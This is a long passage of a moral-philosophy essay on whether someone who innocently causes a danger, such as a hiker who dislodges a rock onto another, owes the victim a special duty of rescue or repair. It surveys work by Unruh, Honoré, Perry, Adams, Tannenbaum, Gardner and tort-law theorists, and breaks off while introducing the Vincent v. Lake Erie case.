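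Hanna could still say that it is odd to forbid pressing button 1 and then forbid undoing the press. But undoing a wrong isn't always right when other people have come to depend on it. If you wrongly take a boat to rescue five swimmers, you shouldn't put them back in the water to return the boat on time. The comparison isn't perfect, since the boat's owner loses much less than the person button 1 will kill.

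The allowing view doesn't explain the pond verdict so easily, because it isn't clear why her own part in the danger should count for more than a second life. Persson calls the contrast between our own agency and everything outside it the self-other divide. Woollard's *If This Is My Body* defends the divide by considering what the permission to allow harm is for. Woollard argues that nothing, not even his own body, really belongs to a person unless he has special authority over it and protection from other people's needs. If Ana's body helped to cause the danger, requiring her to use it to rescue Ben doesn't put her body at his disposal in the way that requiring Cai to help would put Cai's.

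This is a good reason to think that Ana should accept greater sacrifices than Cai, which is how Woollard uses it. It explains the pond verdict less well. The poisoner will be helping somebody whichever choice she makes, and she isn't asking to be left alone, so losing the right to refuse help doesn't determine whom she should help.

### Wronging the victim

Unruh's own explanation is that we have special obligations to the people we have wronged. The poisoner wronged the man by putting him at risk, so she must protect him before she helps strangers. This also fits the road verdict. Similarly, a debtor may have to repay a loan before giving money to someone needier, but she may not rob a passer-by to repay it.

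Hanna considered this explanation and rejected it because it doesn't cover people who haven't yet wronged anyone. In one example, a woman has an illness that will make her violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. Giving the money to charity would prevent much more harm. It still seems that she should buy the drug, although she has no victim to compensate.

Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life. If we can't owe anything to people we haven't wronged yet, we may still have an indirect obligation to avoid wronging them. But the drunk driver would be at fault, and it isn't obvious that a sleepwalker wrongs anybody. She does if she carelessly left her illness untreated, but we can call her careless only if we already believe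 that she should have bought the drug.

Innocent agents raise a similar difficulty after the event. Unruh thinks the verdicts in Poisoner stay the same whether the woman meant to kill, was careless, put the poison in the teapot because it was the only safe place to hide it from a Mad Poisoner, or used arsenic innocently because one of the victims had mislabelled a jar. In that last case, Unruh says, she should drive back to save the people with the teapot as soon as she discovers the mistake, rather than help the strangers. If that is right, she has the special obligation without having been at fault.

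Perhaps she wronged them without being at fault. As with Ana and Ben, that depends on whether the tea drinkers' rights are determined by the facts or require only reasonable precautions.

Appealing to the facts helps less than it seems to, because nobody has drunk the tea yet. If the woman warns the drinkers in time, they won't be injured, so she would wrong them only by failing in the duty that the wrong was supposed to explain. Unruh can avoid this problem by saying that imposing a risk is already a wrong. That is plausible when someone knowingly puts poison in a pot, but much less so when someone reasonably believes she is adding sugar. Ben's case differs in that the rock has already crushed his leg. But if the rock had stopped just above him and was about to slip, Ana would not yet have injured him, and she would surely still have had to hold it back.

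The woman who hides poison from the Mad Poisoner is also hard to describe as wronging anyone. If there was no other safe place and she could easily warn everyone before tea, hiding it in the teapot was permissible on the facts as well as on the evidence. Her duty probably arises because she was allowed to hide it there only on the condition that she would warn people. This doesn't explain a duty in the case of the mislabelled jar or in Ana's, since neither woman knew there was anything to warn people about.

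McMahan gives an example in which a guest at a pool party accidentally, and without doing wrong, knocks another guest into the water, and the other guest starts to drown. McMahan thinks the first guest has an extra reason to save him, because otherwise the first guest will have caused the death as well as failed to prevent it. This seems right, but the extra reason need not be strong. It may be enough to settle which of two equally able people should jump in, and so to choose Ana over Cai, but not enough to outweigh two other lives.

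Unruh also suggests that a blameless agent should take responsibility for what she has done. An example of such an agent is the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's work on moral luck, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. On this view, the agent acquires the duty because the act was hers, and we no longer need to decide whether it wronged anyone. Drawing on Susan Wolf, Unruh adds that we could hardly think of ourselves as individual agents without a sense of responsibility for our own acts.

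Treating innocent harms as wrongs may also weaken the road verdict. Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues from consistency over time that we should minimize our own rights violations. A poisoner who will otherwise have violated two people's rights might then have to drive over the stranger and violate only one person's. The argument doesn't apply if the mislabelled jar means that she hasn't violated the tea drinkers' rights, because running over the stranger would then be her only violation. But anyone who explains her duty by a fact-relative wrong needs another reply to Côté.

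In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) bases the rule against violating rights on the relation between an agent and each person she might harm. This explains why she may not violate one person's right even in order to reduce the number of violations she herself commits. On this view, the poisoner would have to justify herself to the stranger on the road, and she could not do so by pointing out that she has already endangered other people.

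### Arsenic or sugar

Suppose the poisoner isn't sure whether the white powder she put in the tea was arsenic or sugar, and five people are about to drink it. She can either go back and pour the tea away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the poisoner is at least permitted, and perhaps required, to pour the tea away, whether she is 95, 85 or only 75 per cent sure it was arsenic.

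Going back would save 4.75, 4.25 or 3.75 lives on average, while helping the strangers would save five. If she goes back at 75 per cent, she gives up 1.25 expected lives to help people who may be in no danger.

The pond verdict commits us to even more if we multiply the strength of each reason by its probability. If the reason to save one's own victim is more than twice as strong as the reason to save a stranger, she should go back whenever she is at least 50 per cent sure that the powder was arsenic. If it is more than five times as strong, as the version with five drowning strangers requires, she should go back even when she is only 20 per cent sure. Then she would leave five people to die because of tea that was probably harmless. This is hard to accept, which gives us reason to doubt that she should save her victim rather than five strangers even when she is certain about the poison.

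Persson thinks that special concern for one's own wrongdoing has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". He asks why, if violations of rights are bad, you should worry more about your own than about everybody else's. The uncertain poisoner may seem to be letting five people die to avoid doing wrong herself.

Unruh's appeal to special obligations is partly a reply to this charge. People who keep a promise when they could do more good by breaking it may be thinking of the person they promised, not admiring their own reliability. Likewise, the poisoner can go back because of what she owes the people with the teapot. We can tell the two motives apart by supposing that a tree is about to fall and kill one of them before he drinks. She might be relieved that he would no longer die by her hand if she cared only about her own record, but not if she cared about what she owed him.

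But a respectable motive doesn't show how strong the duty is. Unruh accepts that we need to explain why our own agency should matter as much as it seems to in these cases. An obligation to people we have wronged can be quite strong, but if the poisoner was innocent and the powder may have been sugar, she may not have wronged anybody. Choosing her own possible victims over five dying strangers is hardest to defend in that case.

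Persson's further objection concerns the body. If you feel a spasm beginning in your finger that will pull the trigger of a gun and kill Vic, and you don't suppress it, you let yourself kill him, though you never decided to fire. Persson doesn't see how it can matter morally that a twitch comes from inside you rather than outside. Woollard thinks our special relationship to our bodies makes us responsible for what they do. On her view, someone who fainted, fell against the rock and then came round would owe Ben more than Cai does. If Persson is right about the twitch, that person would be no different from any other bystander.

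## Grounding the duty in responsibility for outcomes

Even if Ana never wronged Ben, she may owe him special help because what happened to him is her doing. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré built a theory of outcome responsibility on this thought. *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré 1998) describes someone who unavoidably trips another person and, though not to blame, must apologise, help the other person up and, if necessary, take them for treatment. A bystander might help too, but would have nothing to apologise for.

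### Acting as betting

The theory begins with what counts as an action. Whatever a person does is intentional under some description, but Honoré also counts its unintended results as part of what she did. Oedipus intentionally killed a man who turned out to be his father, so Oedipus killed his father. Ana intentionally took a step, and in doing so she crushed Ben's leg. Someone else's later intervention can prevent a result from counting as part of what she did. If a rescuer carelessly dropped Ben on the way to hospital and broke his arm, Ana would not have broken it.

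We can never be certain how our actions will turn out. A competent driver who sets out from Oxford to Glasgow will probably get there, but it depends partly on the roads, other drivers and luck. Honoré therefore compares acting to placing a bet that things will turn out well. We get credit if they do and discredit if they don't, and nobody may claim the good results while disowning the bad ones. The credit or discredit doesn't have to be moral. For example, a manager gets credit when the market happens to move in the firm's favour, and fans blame a footballer for missing an open goal.

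Honoré welcomes this arrangement because it encourages people to succeed at worthwhile things and to avoid harming others. He also welcomes it because it gives them a character and a history. Without it, their lives would contain only events, with no achievements or failures. His example is Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. Havel wrote to the public prosecutor from detention, asking for release in what he thought were clever terms. The authorities let him go and used the letter to discredit him. It took him five years to stop blaming circumstances and accept the mistake as his own.

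The arrangement also has to be fair. *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited* (Ewing 2015) quotes Honoré's requirement that it be "impartial, reciprocal and over a period, beneficial". Honoré thinks the arrangement meets this requirement for anyone with a minimum capacity to make things turn out well, because over time such a person will generally gain more than she loses.

### A bet that nobody agreed to make

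Ana didn't agree to bet on her steps, and she could hardly have avoided betting on something. Honoré replies that we have many responsibilities we did not choose. If a child's parents die, a relative may have to bring the child up, although the deaths were bad luck for the relative. Honoré expects that many people would not want to live in a society whose morality left out such responsibilities. But the orphan example shows only that bad luck can give someone a duty. The duty of easy rescue shows this too, and Cai has that duty as well as Ana.

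Some people also mostly lose, because they are clumsy or judge badly and do more harm than good. Honoré answers that nobody can know in advance whether she will gain or lose overall, and that even the losers are safer because other people have to answer for harming them. He adds that most of them would not want others to treat them as objects to which things happen. According to Ewing, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry thinks Honoré's claim about minimum capacity is either trivial or false. It is trivial if having the capacity simply means standing to gain from the system, and false if it means anything else, because some people who have it will then lose.

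Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that it can be unjust to force people to make large bets, even at fair odds. Luck may even out over thousands of small successes and blunders, but most people never accidentally endanger a life, and someone who does so once will probably have no equally large success to offset it.

Even if the bet were fair, discredit for the outcome would not imply a duty to climb down to the stream. Honoré says that the person responsible for a bad outcome has a moral obligation to try to put it right, but he allows that this may require only acknowledging what happened and apologising. That is much less than helping a man up and taking him for treatment, and it would not help Ben while the water is rising.

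Ewing traces the trouble to a confusion between two kinds of responsibility that T. M. Scanlon distinguishes. Attributive responsibility concerns what we may attribute to a person when we evaluate her, and substantive responsibility concerns what she owes to others. If a man of very low intelligence negligently burns down his neighbour's house, the fire is attributable to him, but it may be unfair to make him pay for the whole house. Havel's letter is an example of attributive responsibility. Whether Ana has to wade into the stream is a question of substantive responsibility, and the fact that the accident is attributable to her is not enough to settle it.

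The theory may also make too many people responsible. In a *Book Review* of Honoré's collected essays, Budyonny (2000) observes that, on this theory, we are responsible simply because we intervene in the world, and that we intervene by omission as well as by action. Ben's death would then be an outcome of Cai's conduct too if Cai walked on. Honoré can still say that the crushed leg is an outcome of Ana's conduct alone, but then her special duty to prevent the drowning must rest on her responsibility for the leg.

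### Foresight and avoidance

Perry, in *The Mixed Conception of Corrective Justice* (1992), agrees with Honoré that we are responsible for all sufficiently close outcomes of our voluntary acts, including those we could not have foreseen. He treats the duty to avert harm differently from the duty to repair it. Someone who injures another without fault, he says, has a duty to get help "of a strength and kind that others do not have". This is the difference between Ana and Cai that we are looking for, but Perry gives it as an example of the effect of outcome responsibility, without arguing for it.

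Perry is more cautious about repair. Being responsible for a loss gives a person only a potential duty to make it good. To decide who should bear the loss, we have to compare the victim with everyone responsible for it, who may include the victim. Perry thinks an injurer normally has to pay only if her conduct was faulty or something like it. Someone who takes a stranger's insulin to save himself from a coma acts justifiably, but Perry would have him compensate her because he deliberately benefits himself by imposing a loss on her. Ana took nothing from Ben. On this view she must get help for him, but she probably doesn't have to pay for his leg.

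Perry later narrowed the theory, in *Responsibility for Outcomes, Risk, and the Law of Torts* (2001). Postema, in *Search for an Explanatory Theory of Torts*, sets out the new conditions. A person is responsible for an outcome if and only if:

1. she causally contributed to it;
2. she had the capacities necessary to foresee that her action might produce it; and
3. she had the ability and opportunity to avoid it, on the basis of what she could have foreseen.

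She need not have thought about the danger, but she must have had the capacities herself. It isn't enough that an average reasonable person would have had them. Perry still needs to compare the parties to an accident, because both often meet these conditions. When two drivers collide, each could have foreseen a crash and stayed at home. So we also ask whether any of the responsible people were at fault or imposed the risk on the person who was harmed.

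Judith Jarvis Thomson gives a standard example of a harm that nobody could foresee. A woman comes home and flips her light switch as she does every night, but this time it sends a current into the house next door and electrocutes her neighbour. She would be responsible on Honoré's theory and on Perry's earlier theory, but not on Perry's later one, which requires that the harm be foreseeable. McMahan uses a similar condition to decide whom we may harm in self-defence.

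Whether Ana meets the condition depends again on how we describe the danger. She could have foreseen the accident in a general way, since rocks sometimes roll onto people. But the woman at the switch also knew that electricity sometimes kills people. If this sort of knowledge is enough, both women are responsible, but if responsibility requires some sign of the particular danger, such as a sign that this rock was loose, neither of them is. A defender of the condition could look for a standard in between, such as the ordinary dangers of an activity, since rolling stones are a recognised danger on hillsides, while light switches that kill someone are not a recognised danger of going home.

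Ewing explains why avoidability matters by drawing on Scanlon's view that a person has less of a complaint about bearing a burden if she had a good opportunity to avoid it. People have an especially good opportunity to avoid harming others wrongfully, because they need only refrain from acting wrongly. This argument is strong against a careless driver but much weaker against Ana, whose only sure way of avoiding the accident was to give up walking on hills.

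Ewing also shows that the argument doesn't connect an injurer with her own victim. A fund could compensate every victim of wrongdoing and charge wrongdoers in proportion to their fault. Wrongdoers could avoid paying into it too, and more reliably than now, since their bills would no longer depend on whether their carelessness happened to hurt anybody. So avoidability may make it permissible to burden someone, but it gives no reason to choose the person who caused this injury. Ewing looks for that reason in the way outcomes change relationships. If two drivers are equally negligent and one kills a child, the child's family has reason to treat that driver differently, though the other is no better a person. Ewing admits that this is only the beginning of an explanation.

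All these arguments concern the moment of the step. Once Ana sees Ben in the stream, she can foresee that he will drown, and she can prevent it. So even if she isn't responsible for his leg under Perry's later conditions, she might well be responsible for his death if she leaves him there. The same would be true of the woman at the switch if she heard her neighbour scream and had time to cut the power. So an unforeseeable accident might excuse someone from paying for the damage already done, but not from preventing more.

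This seems the right result, but Cai can also foresee the drowning and prevent it. Causal contribution is the only one of the three conditions that Ana meets and Cai doesn't. Perry holds that causation alone cannot settle who must bear a loss. He would have to explain why it matters more before the loss occurs, and his remark about the special duty to get help doesn't do so.

### Owning a risk

Adams, an American philosopher, starts from duties that people had before anything went wrong. He defends four theses:

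- People can be responsible for bad outcomes without fault mainly because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose.
- Several people can share the ownership of a risk, and often they should.
- A duty to compensate for an outcome is typically an extension of an earlier responsibility to secure good outcomes, and prevent bad ones, in the same area.
- Responsibility for outcomes gets most of its moral force from the fact that people count on one another, and need to.

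Adams's clearest example is Ed, a builder who contracts to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed acts sensibly, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays him. He owes the college an apology and an explanation, and perhaps a financial penalty, however good the explanation is. He promised a building, and the college made plans that depended on it. Adams says Ed owned the risks of the project and therefore owns the result.

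Drivers are responsible for the risks they create, even without a formal agreement. Suppose a pedestrian carelessly darts into the road and a careful driver hits him. Honoré says the driver must stop, send for an ambulance and help in the meantime, simply because he has hurt the pedestrian. Adams agrees, and thinks the duty falls on the driver more clearly and stringently than on a bystander, because the driver was already responsible for protecting people from his driving. We let people drive only because they accept this responsibility, and it doesn't end when the car hits someone.

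This account explains a duty to avert better than the betting argument does. It implies that the driver must act before anyone is injured, and we don't have to decide whether he has already wronged anyone. If his parked car begins to roll towards a playground, he has to go after it for the same reason he had to check the handbrake.

It is less certain how much of this applies to Ana. Drivers take a test, obey a long list of rules and, in many places, must carry insurance. Hikers don't, although people below a cliff do rely on climbers to shout when a stone comes loose. Ana was probably responsible for looking where she put her feet and for keeping an eye on people below. This responsibility seems to extend to going after a rock she has set rolling, though someone could reply that she was responsible only for taking care, and that she took it. Adams would say that Ben needed the rock not to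 hit him, and that her care was for the sake of that outcome. Still, if responsibility depends on what people count on, Ana's may be weaker than a driver's, although her foot moved the rock as directly as a driver moves a car.

Adams also holds people responsible when they have not acted at all. Employers must help workers injured on the job, even when the worker's own ordinary slip caused the accident, because the employer's project made the slip so harmful. Parents must pay for a window their child has broken. Adams, who was a young child in 1945, says he shares in America's responsibility for the atomic bombing of Japan, though this mainly requires him to be humble towards the victims and willing to share any burdens the nation takes on.

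The woman with the light switch may therefore be responsible as the person in charge of the wiring. If a guest had flipped the switch, the owner would still be responsible and the guest might not be. This fits the way the law often holds owners liable for dangerous things on their land, but it moves responsibility away from the person who set off the harm. On Adams's view, an innocent creator of a threat, much like Miller's lifeguard, has a special duty because looking after a certain danger was already his job. On this view, someone whose act endangers another in a way that was nobody's job to prevent has no such duty.

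Adams also does not hold an ordinary mistake heavily against the victim. In Scanlon's example, a city removes hazardous waste and warns people to stay indoors. One man forgets the warning, exercises outside as the trucks pass, and damages his lungs. Adams thinks the city should help him, because its project made a common lapse of memory so dangerous. If Ben had forgotten a sign telling hikers not to linger under the slope, that could weaken his claim to compensation under Perry's comparison. Adams's reasoning applies less clearly to Ana, since she did not put up the sign or lay out the path.

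### Acting well and still falling short

Adams's account requires a prior job, while Julie Tannenbaum's requires only an action and an aim that everyone ought to have. In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Tannenbaum (2018) holds that people are responsible for morally inadequate actions, and that a need for repair marks an action as inadequate. The agent has something to make up for and someone to make it up to, which gives her reasons that a bystander lacks.

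She distinguishes three ways in which an action can be inadequate. It can be wrong and blameworthy, as when a student texts while driving and injures a pedestrian. It can be what she calls a mere moral failure, as when her friend carried her child through a restaurant, watching his feet because the floor was wet, and banged the child's head on a low lamp. He ought to have looked up, and could have thought to, but he forgot, as careful people sometimes do. Or it can meet every obligation and still turn out badly.

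Darin Strauss's accident belongs in the last group. He was driving within the speed limit and with due care when a girl from his school turned her bicycle into his path, and he killed her. He had no way of knowing that he should take another road or drive at another speed. Tannenbaum explains what was inadequate about his driving by comparing it to tennis. A player can choose the right shot and hit it as she meant to, but lose the point because an unpredictable gust carries the ball out. A different shot would have landed in. Strauss aimed, as every driver must, to drive without harming anyone, and he failed although he was physically able to succeed.

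Ana's step and the flick of the light switch are inadequate in the same way, so Tannenbaum's account doesn't need Perry's foreseeability condition. It also gives Ana a natural reason to act now. While Ben is alive, she can still achieve the aim of not killing anyone by getting him out of the water. But she would also achieve it if Cai got him out. So the aim gives her a reason to make sure that someone rescues Ben, but doesn't settle whether she or Cai should do it.

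The tennis comparison is weakest as an explanation of the duty to repair. A player who hits the ball out has failed, but she owes nobody anything for it. Tannenbaum can reply that moral aims concern other people, so failing in them affects our relationships with those people. In another of her examples, a doctor prescribes penicillin for a patient who has taken it safely before, and this time a rare reaction scars the patient and blinds one eye. We would think badly of a doctor who never visited the patient afterward, but it is less obvious that this doctor must make sacrifices for the patient that another doctor need not make.

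Tannenbaum also extends the account to failures to help. A soldier, John, notices that a comrade seems unsettled after a mission and considers talking to him, but reasonably decides not to intrude. That night the comrade kills himself. Tannenbaum thinks John is responsible for failing to aid him, though John did nothing wrong. Suppose Cai had passed Ben earlier and thought of mentioning that stones sometimes fall there, but reasonably decided that would be fussy. If everyone must aim to look out for others, Cai might have something to make up to Ben too. Tannenbaum could answer that John had a particular duty to care about his comrades, and that strangers on a hillside have no such duty to each other. But then the special relationship provides much of the explanation, as the earlier job does for Adams.

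### The lorry driver's regret

Much of this discussion goes back to Williams's example of a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. Anyone who hears of the accident can regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, a feeling Williams calls agent-regret. He thinks other people would rightly try to comfort the driver, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort too easily.

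*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes agent-regret as something like self-reproach for harm that the driver caused but was not morally responsible for. That sounds irrational, and one reply is that the driver is simply making a mistake. The mistake would be common. Tannenbaum cites psychologists who have found that drivers who harm someone without being at fault are more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder than drivers who were at fault. This shows how strong the feeling can be, but strong feelings can rest on false beliefs.

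Tannenbaum thinks the driver's feeling rests on a true belief, that his action was morally inadequate. Adams offers a different defence, using Thomas Nagel's example of a man who accidentally drops someone from a twelfth-storey window while rescuing him from a burning building. Witnesses will be horrified, but we expect the rescuer to feel terrible about his own part in it as well. Anyone who seriously tries to save a person wants to succeed, so if the rescuer felt nothing more than the witnesses did, we would doubt how much he had wanted to succeed.

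Both defences may be sound without showing that the driver owes anybody anything. Agent-regret concerns what has already happened, and often nothing can be done for the victim by the time anyone feels it. Ana could be sick with regret and stay on the path, or she could climb down in a bad temper, feel nothing, and still give Ben what he needs by freeing him. A fitting feeling is at best evidence of a duty. Even if it is appropriate for the driver to want to make amends, someone who thinks he owes nothing can explain that wish as sympathy or grief.

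In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, without drawing the boundaries of what one has done too narrowly. A guest who breaks a vase through no fault of her own shows this virtue by offering to replace the vase. Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, and the comparison fits the guest well, since it would be unpleasant of the host to hand her a bill and unpleasant of her not to offer. But generous people give more than others can demand. If Ana's readiness to help is a virtue of this kind, we can think less of her for walking away, but Ben has no special claim on her.

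David Enoch comes closer to defending a duty. He thinks that an agent like the lorry driver is not initially responsible for the death but can take responsibility for it, and that doing so changes what he owes, much as making a promise does. Enoch also thinks that morality sometimes requires him to take responsibility. He applies this view to things closely connected to a person's agency but not part of it, such as what his children or his country have done. On this view, the driver's friends are right to tell him that he isn't responsible, but he is also right to take responsibility.

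On Enoch's view, Ana would be in a position like the lifeguard's once she had accepted responsibility for the accident on the hillside, and we could criticise her if she refused. But we would still need to know why she has to accept it and Cai doesn't. Saying that the accident was closer to her agency than to his only restates the fact we began with. Requiring Ana to take responsibility first also seems unnecessary in an emergency, because if morality can require her to accept a duty to rescue Ben, it could simply require her to rescue him.

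To test whether Ana's duty is owed to Ben, suppose that she sees that Cai is willing to help and walks away, and Cai makes some sacrifice to get Ben out. Ben would surely have a complaint against Ana that he would not have against Cai if Cai had left the job to her. Cai would have a complaint against Ana too. Wolf's virtue doesn't explain these complaints, because nobody can complain on his own behalf about missing out on someone's generosity. Agent-regret doesn't explain them either, since Ana may have plenty of it. Adams's account explains them best, provided that Ben could count on hikers to deal with the stones they dislodge.

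If there is such a duty, other people need a way to respond to Ana that recognises it without accusing her. Strauss's friends correctly told him that he was not to blame, and the girl's parents agreed at first but later sued him. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks to tort law and restorative justice for ways of responding to faultless harm that don't blame the person who caused it. Adams notes that we can pay an insurer to take over much of the cost of our accidents, and finds nothing shabby in this. Tannenbaum replies, in effect, that an insurer can't repair the relationship. This disagreement matters mostly after the rescue, since an insurer can't lift a rock off someone's leg either.

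### People who never acted

Suppose, finally, that Ana fainted, fell against the rock and woke to find Ben trapped. Honoré, Perry and Tannenbaum all begin with something the agent did, so on their theories Ana is a bystander, as is the person the wind blows down the well. The exception would be if Ana had set out knowing that she might faint, since that would itself be a choice to take a risk.

If that seems right, it supports the idea that agency is what matters. But the two Anas differ only in that one stepped on a rock that had always held, and the other fell on it. Neither meant to move it or had any reason to expect it to move, and it is hard to believe that Ben may ask much more of the one who stepped. Someone who thinks both owe him more than Cai does needs another ground, perhaps the special relationship to our own bodies that Woollard appeals to. Someone who thinks neither does could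 say that the careful step involves too little of Ana's agency to matter. Theories of outcome responsibility require a difference between the two women, and that difference looks smaller the less foreseeable the accident was.

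## Grounding the duty in corrective justice and fairness

Ana's accident crushed Ben's leg. If the law does nothing, Ben will bear the cost. A rule of strict liability would shift it to Ana even though she was careful. Lawyers have argued about such rules for centuries, mostly with money in mind, but some of their arguments also help settle whether she has to go down to the stream.

Many of these arguments appeal to corrective justice, which Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, explains through Aristotle's contrast with distributive justice. Distributive justice concerns how to divide goods and burdens among several people. Corrective justice concerns whether to reverse what happened between two people when one has gained something from the other or lost something to the other. This definition doesn't settle when a reversal is right.

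### Cause and wrongdoing

The simplest answer comes from the American legal scholar Richard Epstein, who argued that people should bear the losses they cause, however careful they were. *Property, Wrongfulness and the Duty to Compensate* (Coleman 1987) examines the arguments Epstein offered for this view at different times.

If Ana had crushed her own leg, she would have had to bear the loss herself, so on Epstein's view she can't complain about bearing it when the leg is Ben's. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib replied that the comparison works equally well in reverse. People who injure themselves can't recover their losses from anyone, so perhaps Ben can't either.

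Epstein also argued that people are morally responsible for what they cause. Coleman answers that a business can harm a rival through fair competition without owing it anything, and that people are sometimes responsible for harms they didn't cause but ought to have prevented. Saying that Ana must restore a balance she upset between herself and Ben doesn't help either, since we don't reverse every change that leaves someone worse off.

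Epstein finally appealed to property, arguing that if owners can recover only from negligent strangers, the law has taken away part of what they own. Coleman replies that ownership can take many forms. Suppose I own a house that you may use whenever you like, provided you pay me rent each time. I might get little out of it, but the house would still be mine. So the concept of ownership doesn't determine how much protection people should have against careful strangers. Epstein has since defended strict liability again, in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, arguing that it can work if it relies on a rigorous conception of causation. Such a conception might help distinguish Ana from Dora, who stopped Ben to ask the way, but we would still need to know why causing an injury is enough to make someone pay for it.

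Weinrib thinks that causing the injury isn't enough to ground the duty. That Ana injured Ben explains why he is the person to compensate, if she must compensate anyone, but only her having done wrong can explain why she must. In his phrase, "causation without wrongfulness is blind." He adds that strict liability always ranks the victim's property above the injurer's freedom to act, and a rule of no liability always does the opposite, so only a negligence rule treats the two as equals. Coleman doubts this, because a strict rule can also treat people equally by giving everyone the same protection and the same risk of having to pay.

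Coleman holds that people are entitled to repair when their rights are invaded, even innocently, but that when their interests are merely set back, as by a competitor, they are entitled to repair only if the conduct was wrongful. Ben presumably has a right that people not crush his leg, so he is entitled to repair. In Coleman's view, Ana need not be the one to provide it, because a public fund could pay the bill and satisfy corrective justice. Coleman suspected in 1987 that the usual reason for charging injurers was deterrence. That is a poor reason for charging Ana, since the prospect of a bill would not have helped her foresee that the rock was about to move.

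### Four positions on strict liability

Steel distinguishes four views of a person who causes harm despite taking reasonable precautions:

1. There is no strict liability. Ana has a reason to compensate Ben, but no duty.
2. People can violate certain rights however careful they are, and only those rights give rise to strict liability. If Ben's right against accidental injury isn't one of them, Ana owes him nothing.
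3. Everyone has a general right, judged by the facts, not to be harmed. Ana wronged Ben and must compensate him, though the law might excuse her for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of insuring against such accidents.
4. Some people must compensate because they violated a strict right, and others because it would be unfair if they didn't, even though they wronged nobody.

The legal scholar Gregory Keating holds a version of the fourth view. He understands strict rights as rights to control one's own body and things. If I sell your bicycle, reasonably believing it is mine, I violate your right, and one of us must bear the loss. Keating thinks it more unjust to leave the loss with the innocent victim than to shift it to the innocent violator.

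Steel asks why this argument doesn't apply to Ben's leg. One possible answer is that people can usually ask before using others' things, but nobody can be sure of never causing an accident, so a strict right against accidental harm would make people afraid to do anything. Steel thinks this would be unlikely if the rule covered only foreseeable risks that people take for their own benefit. In any case, the worry about fear concerns what the law should enforce, not what rights people have. If lawsuits made doctors too timid, patients would still have a right to careful treatment.

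Another answer is that a duty can't guide someone who has no way of knowing she is about to breach it. Steel points out that this objection applies equally to Keating's strict rights over property. That is a good reply to Keating, but someone could take it as a reason to give up strict rights altogether. It would therefore help to explain Ana's duty without first deciding whether she wronged Ben.

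### A reason that outlasts the injury

Gardner's explanation begins with an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. I promise to take my children to the beach today, but a student is in serious trouble and only I can help, so I spend the day with the student. I am justified in breaking the promise, but I must still take the children at the next suitable opportunity, even if I make no new promise.

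Gardner argues that the reasons for an obligation survive its breach and, other things being equal, support a second obligation to do the next best thing. He calls this the continuity thesis. He doesn't think the second obligation is the first in a weaker form. If I had an obligation to take the children out today and didn't, it is too late to keep it. But I can still act on the reasons I had for keeping it, such as sparing the children disappointment. Going tomorrow will disappoint them less than going next month, and if the weather turns bad, the ice rink will be better than nothing. Similarly, a passenger who accidentally rides past the stop she paid for can no longer pay in advance, but she can still make sure the company gets its money.

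The thesis also applies to duties not to do something. Once a careless driver has injured someone, she can no longer comply with her duty not to injure him. But if part of the reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, she can still limit the damage by paying for his treatment and lost earnings. This satisfies the original reason only in part, and Gardner thinks the part left unsatisfied makes it rational for her to feel regret. On this view, compensation and regret are responses to the same reason.

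This naturally connects the duty to repair with the duty to avert. Before Ana stepped on the rock, she had a reason not to harm Ben. While the rock was rolling, the best she could do was shout. Now she can still prevent his death, and later she may be able to help with his hospital bills. On the continuity thesis, these are successive ways of responding to one reason.

It is unclear, however, why that reason should be especially Ana's, since Cai also has reason to care how Ben's life goes. If the reason not to injure Ben is only that injuries are bad for him, then the reason that remains after the accident applies to both Ana and Cai. Ana has a special reason afterward only if she had one to begin with, as Foot and Quinn think we do when we would be the ones doing the harm. The continuity thesis can explain why that special reason persists after the step, but not why Ana had it in the first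 place.

The beach example also involves a breach of obligation, though a justified one. If Ben was entitled only to reasonable care, Ana breached no obligation. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek is among those who think people who take reasonable precautions have no duty to compensate. Steel sums up the reasoning as "no duty in, no duty out." Gardner accepts that some corrections don't depend on an earlier wrong. Someone who receives a payment by mistake, for example, should return it, but Ana has nothing of Ben's to give back.

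Gardner's treatment of negligence suggests a better answer. He thinks a person can commit that wrong by failing, without justification, to act on reasons that aren't themselves duties. So there may have been a reason for Ana not to step on the rock even if she had no duty not to. Whether the same reason now amounts to a duty depends on why it didn't before. If it was because she couldn't have known of the danger, that changed when she saw Ben in the stream. If it was because people should be free to go for walks without paying for every accident, that still counts against a duty to pay the hospital bill, but it doesn't count, or counts less, against a duty to climb down. So the continuity thesis supports a duty to avert harm more strongly than a duty to repair it.

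*Compensation and continuity* (2020) distinguishes three versions of the thesis, in which either the duty, the victim's right or the underlying reasons continue, and finds all three defensible. Only the version about reasons helps if Ben had no right against a careful step. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the thesis against critics who object that it neglects wrongdoing's role in justifying a duty to repair. Even if those critics are right about wrongdoers, their objection matters little here, because we are looking for a duty that doesn't depend on wrongdoing.

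### The ship and the dock

Fairness may require someone to pay for damage that she was right to cause. In November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm blew up. The wind reached 50 miles an hour, and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each line as it broke or chafed, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown prudent seamanship but still made the shipowner pay.

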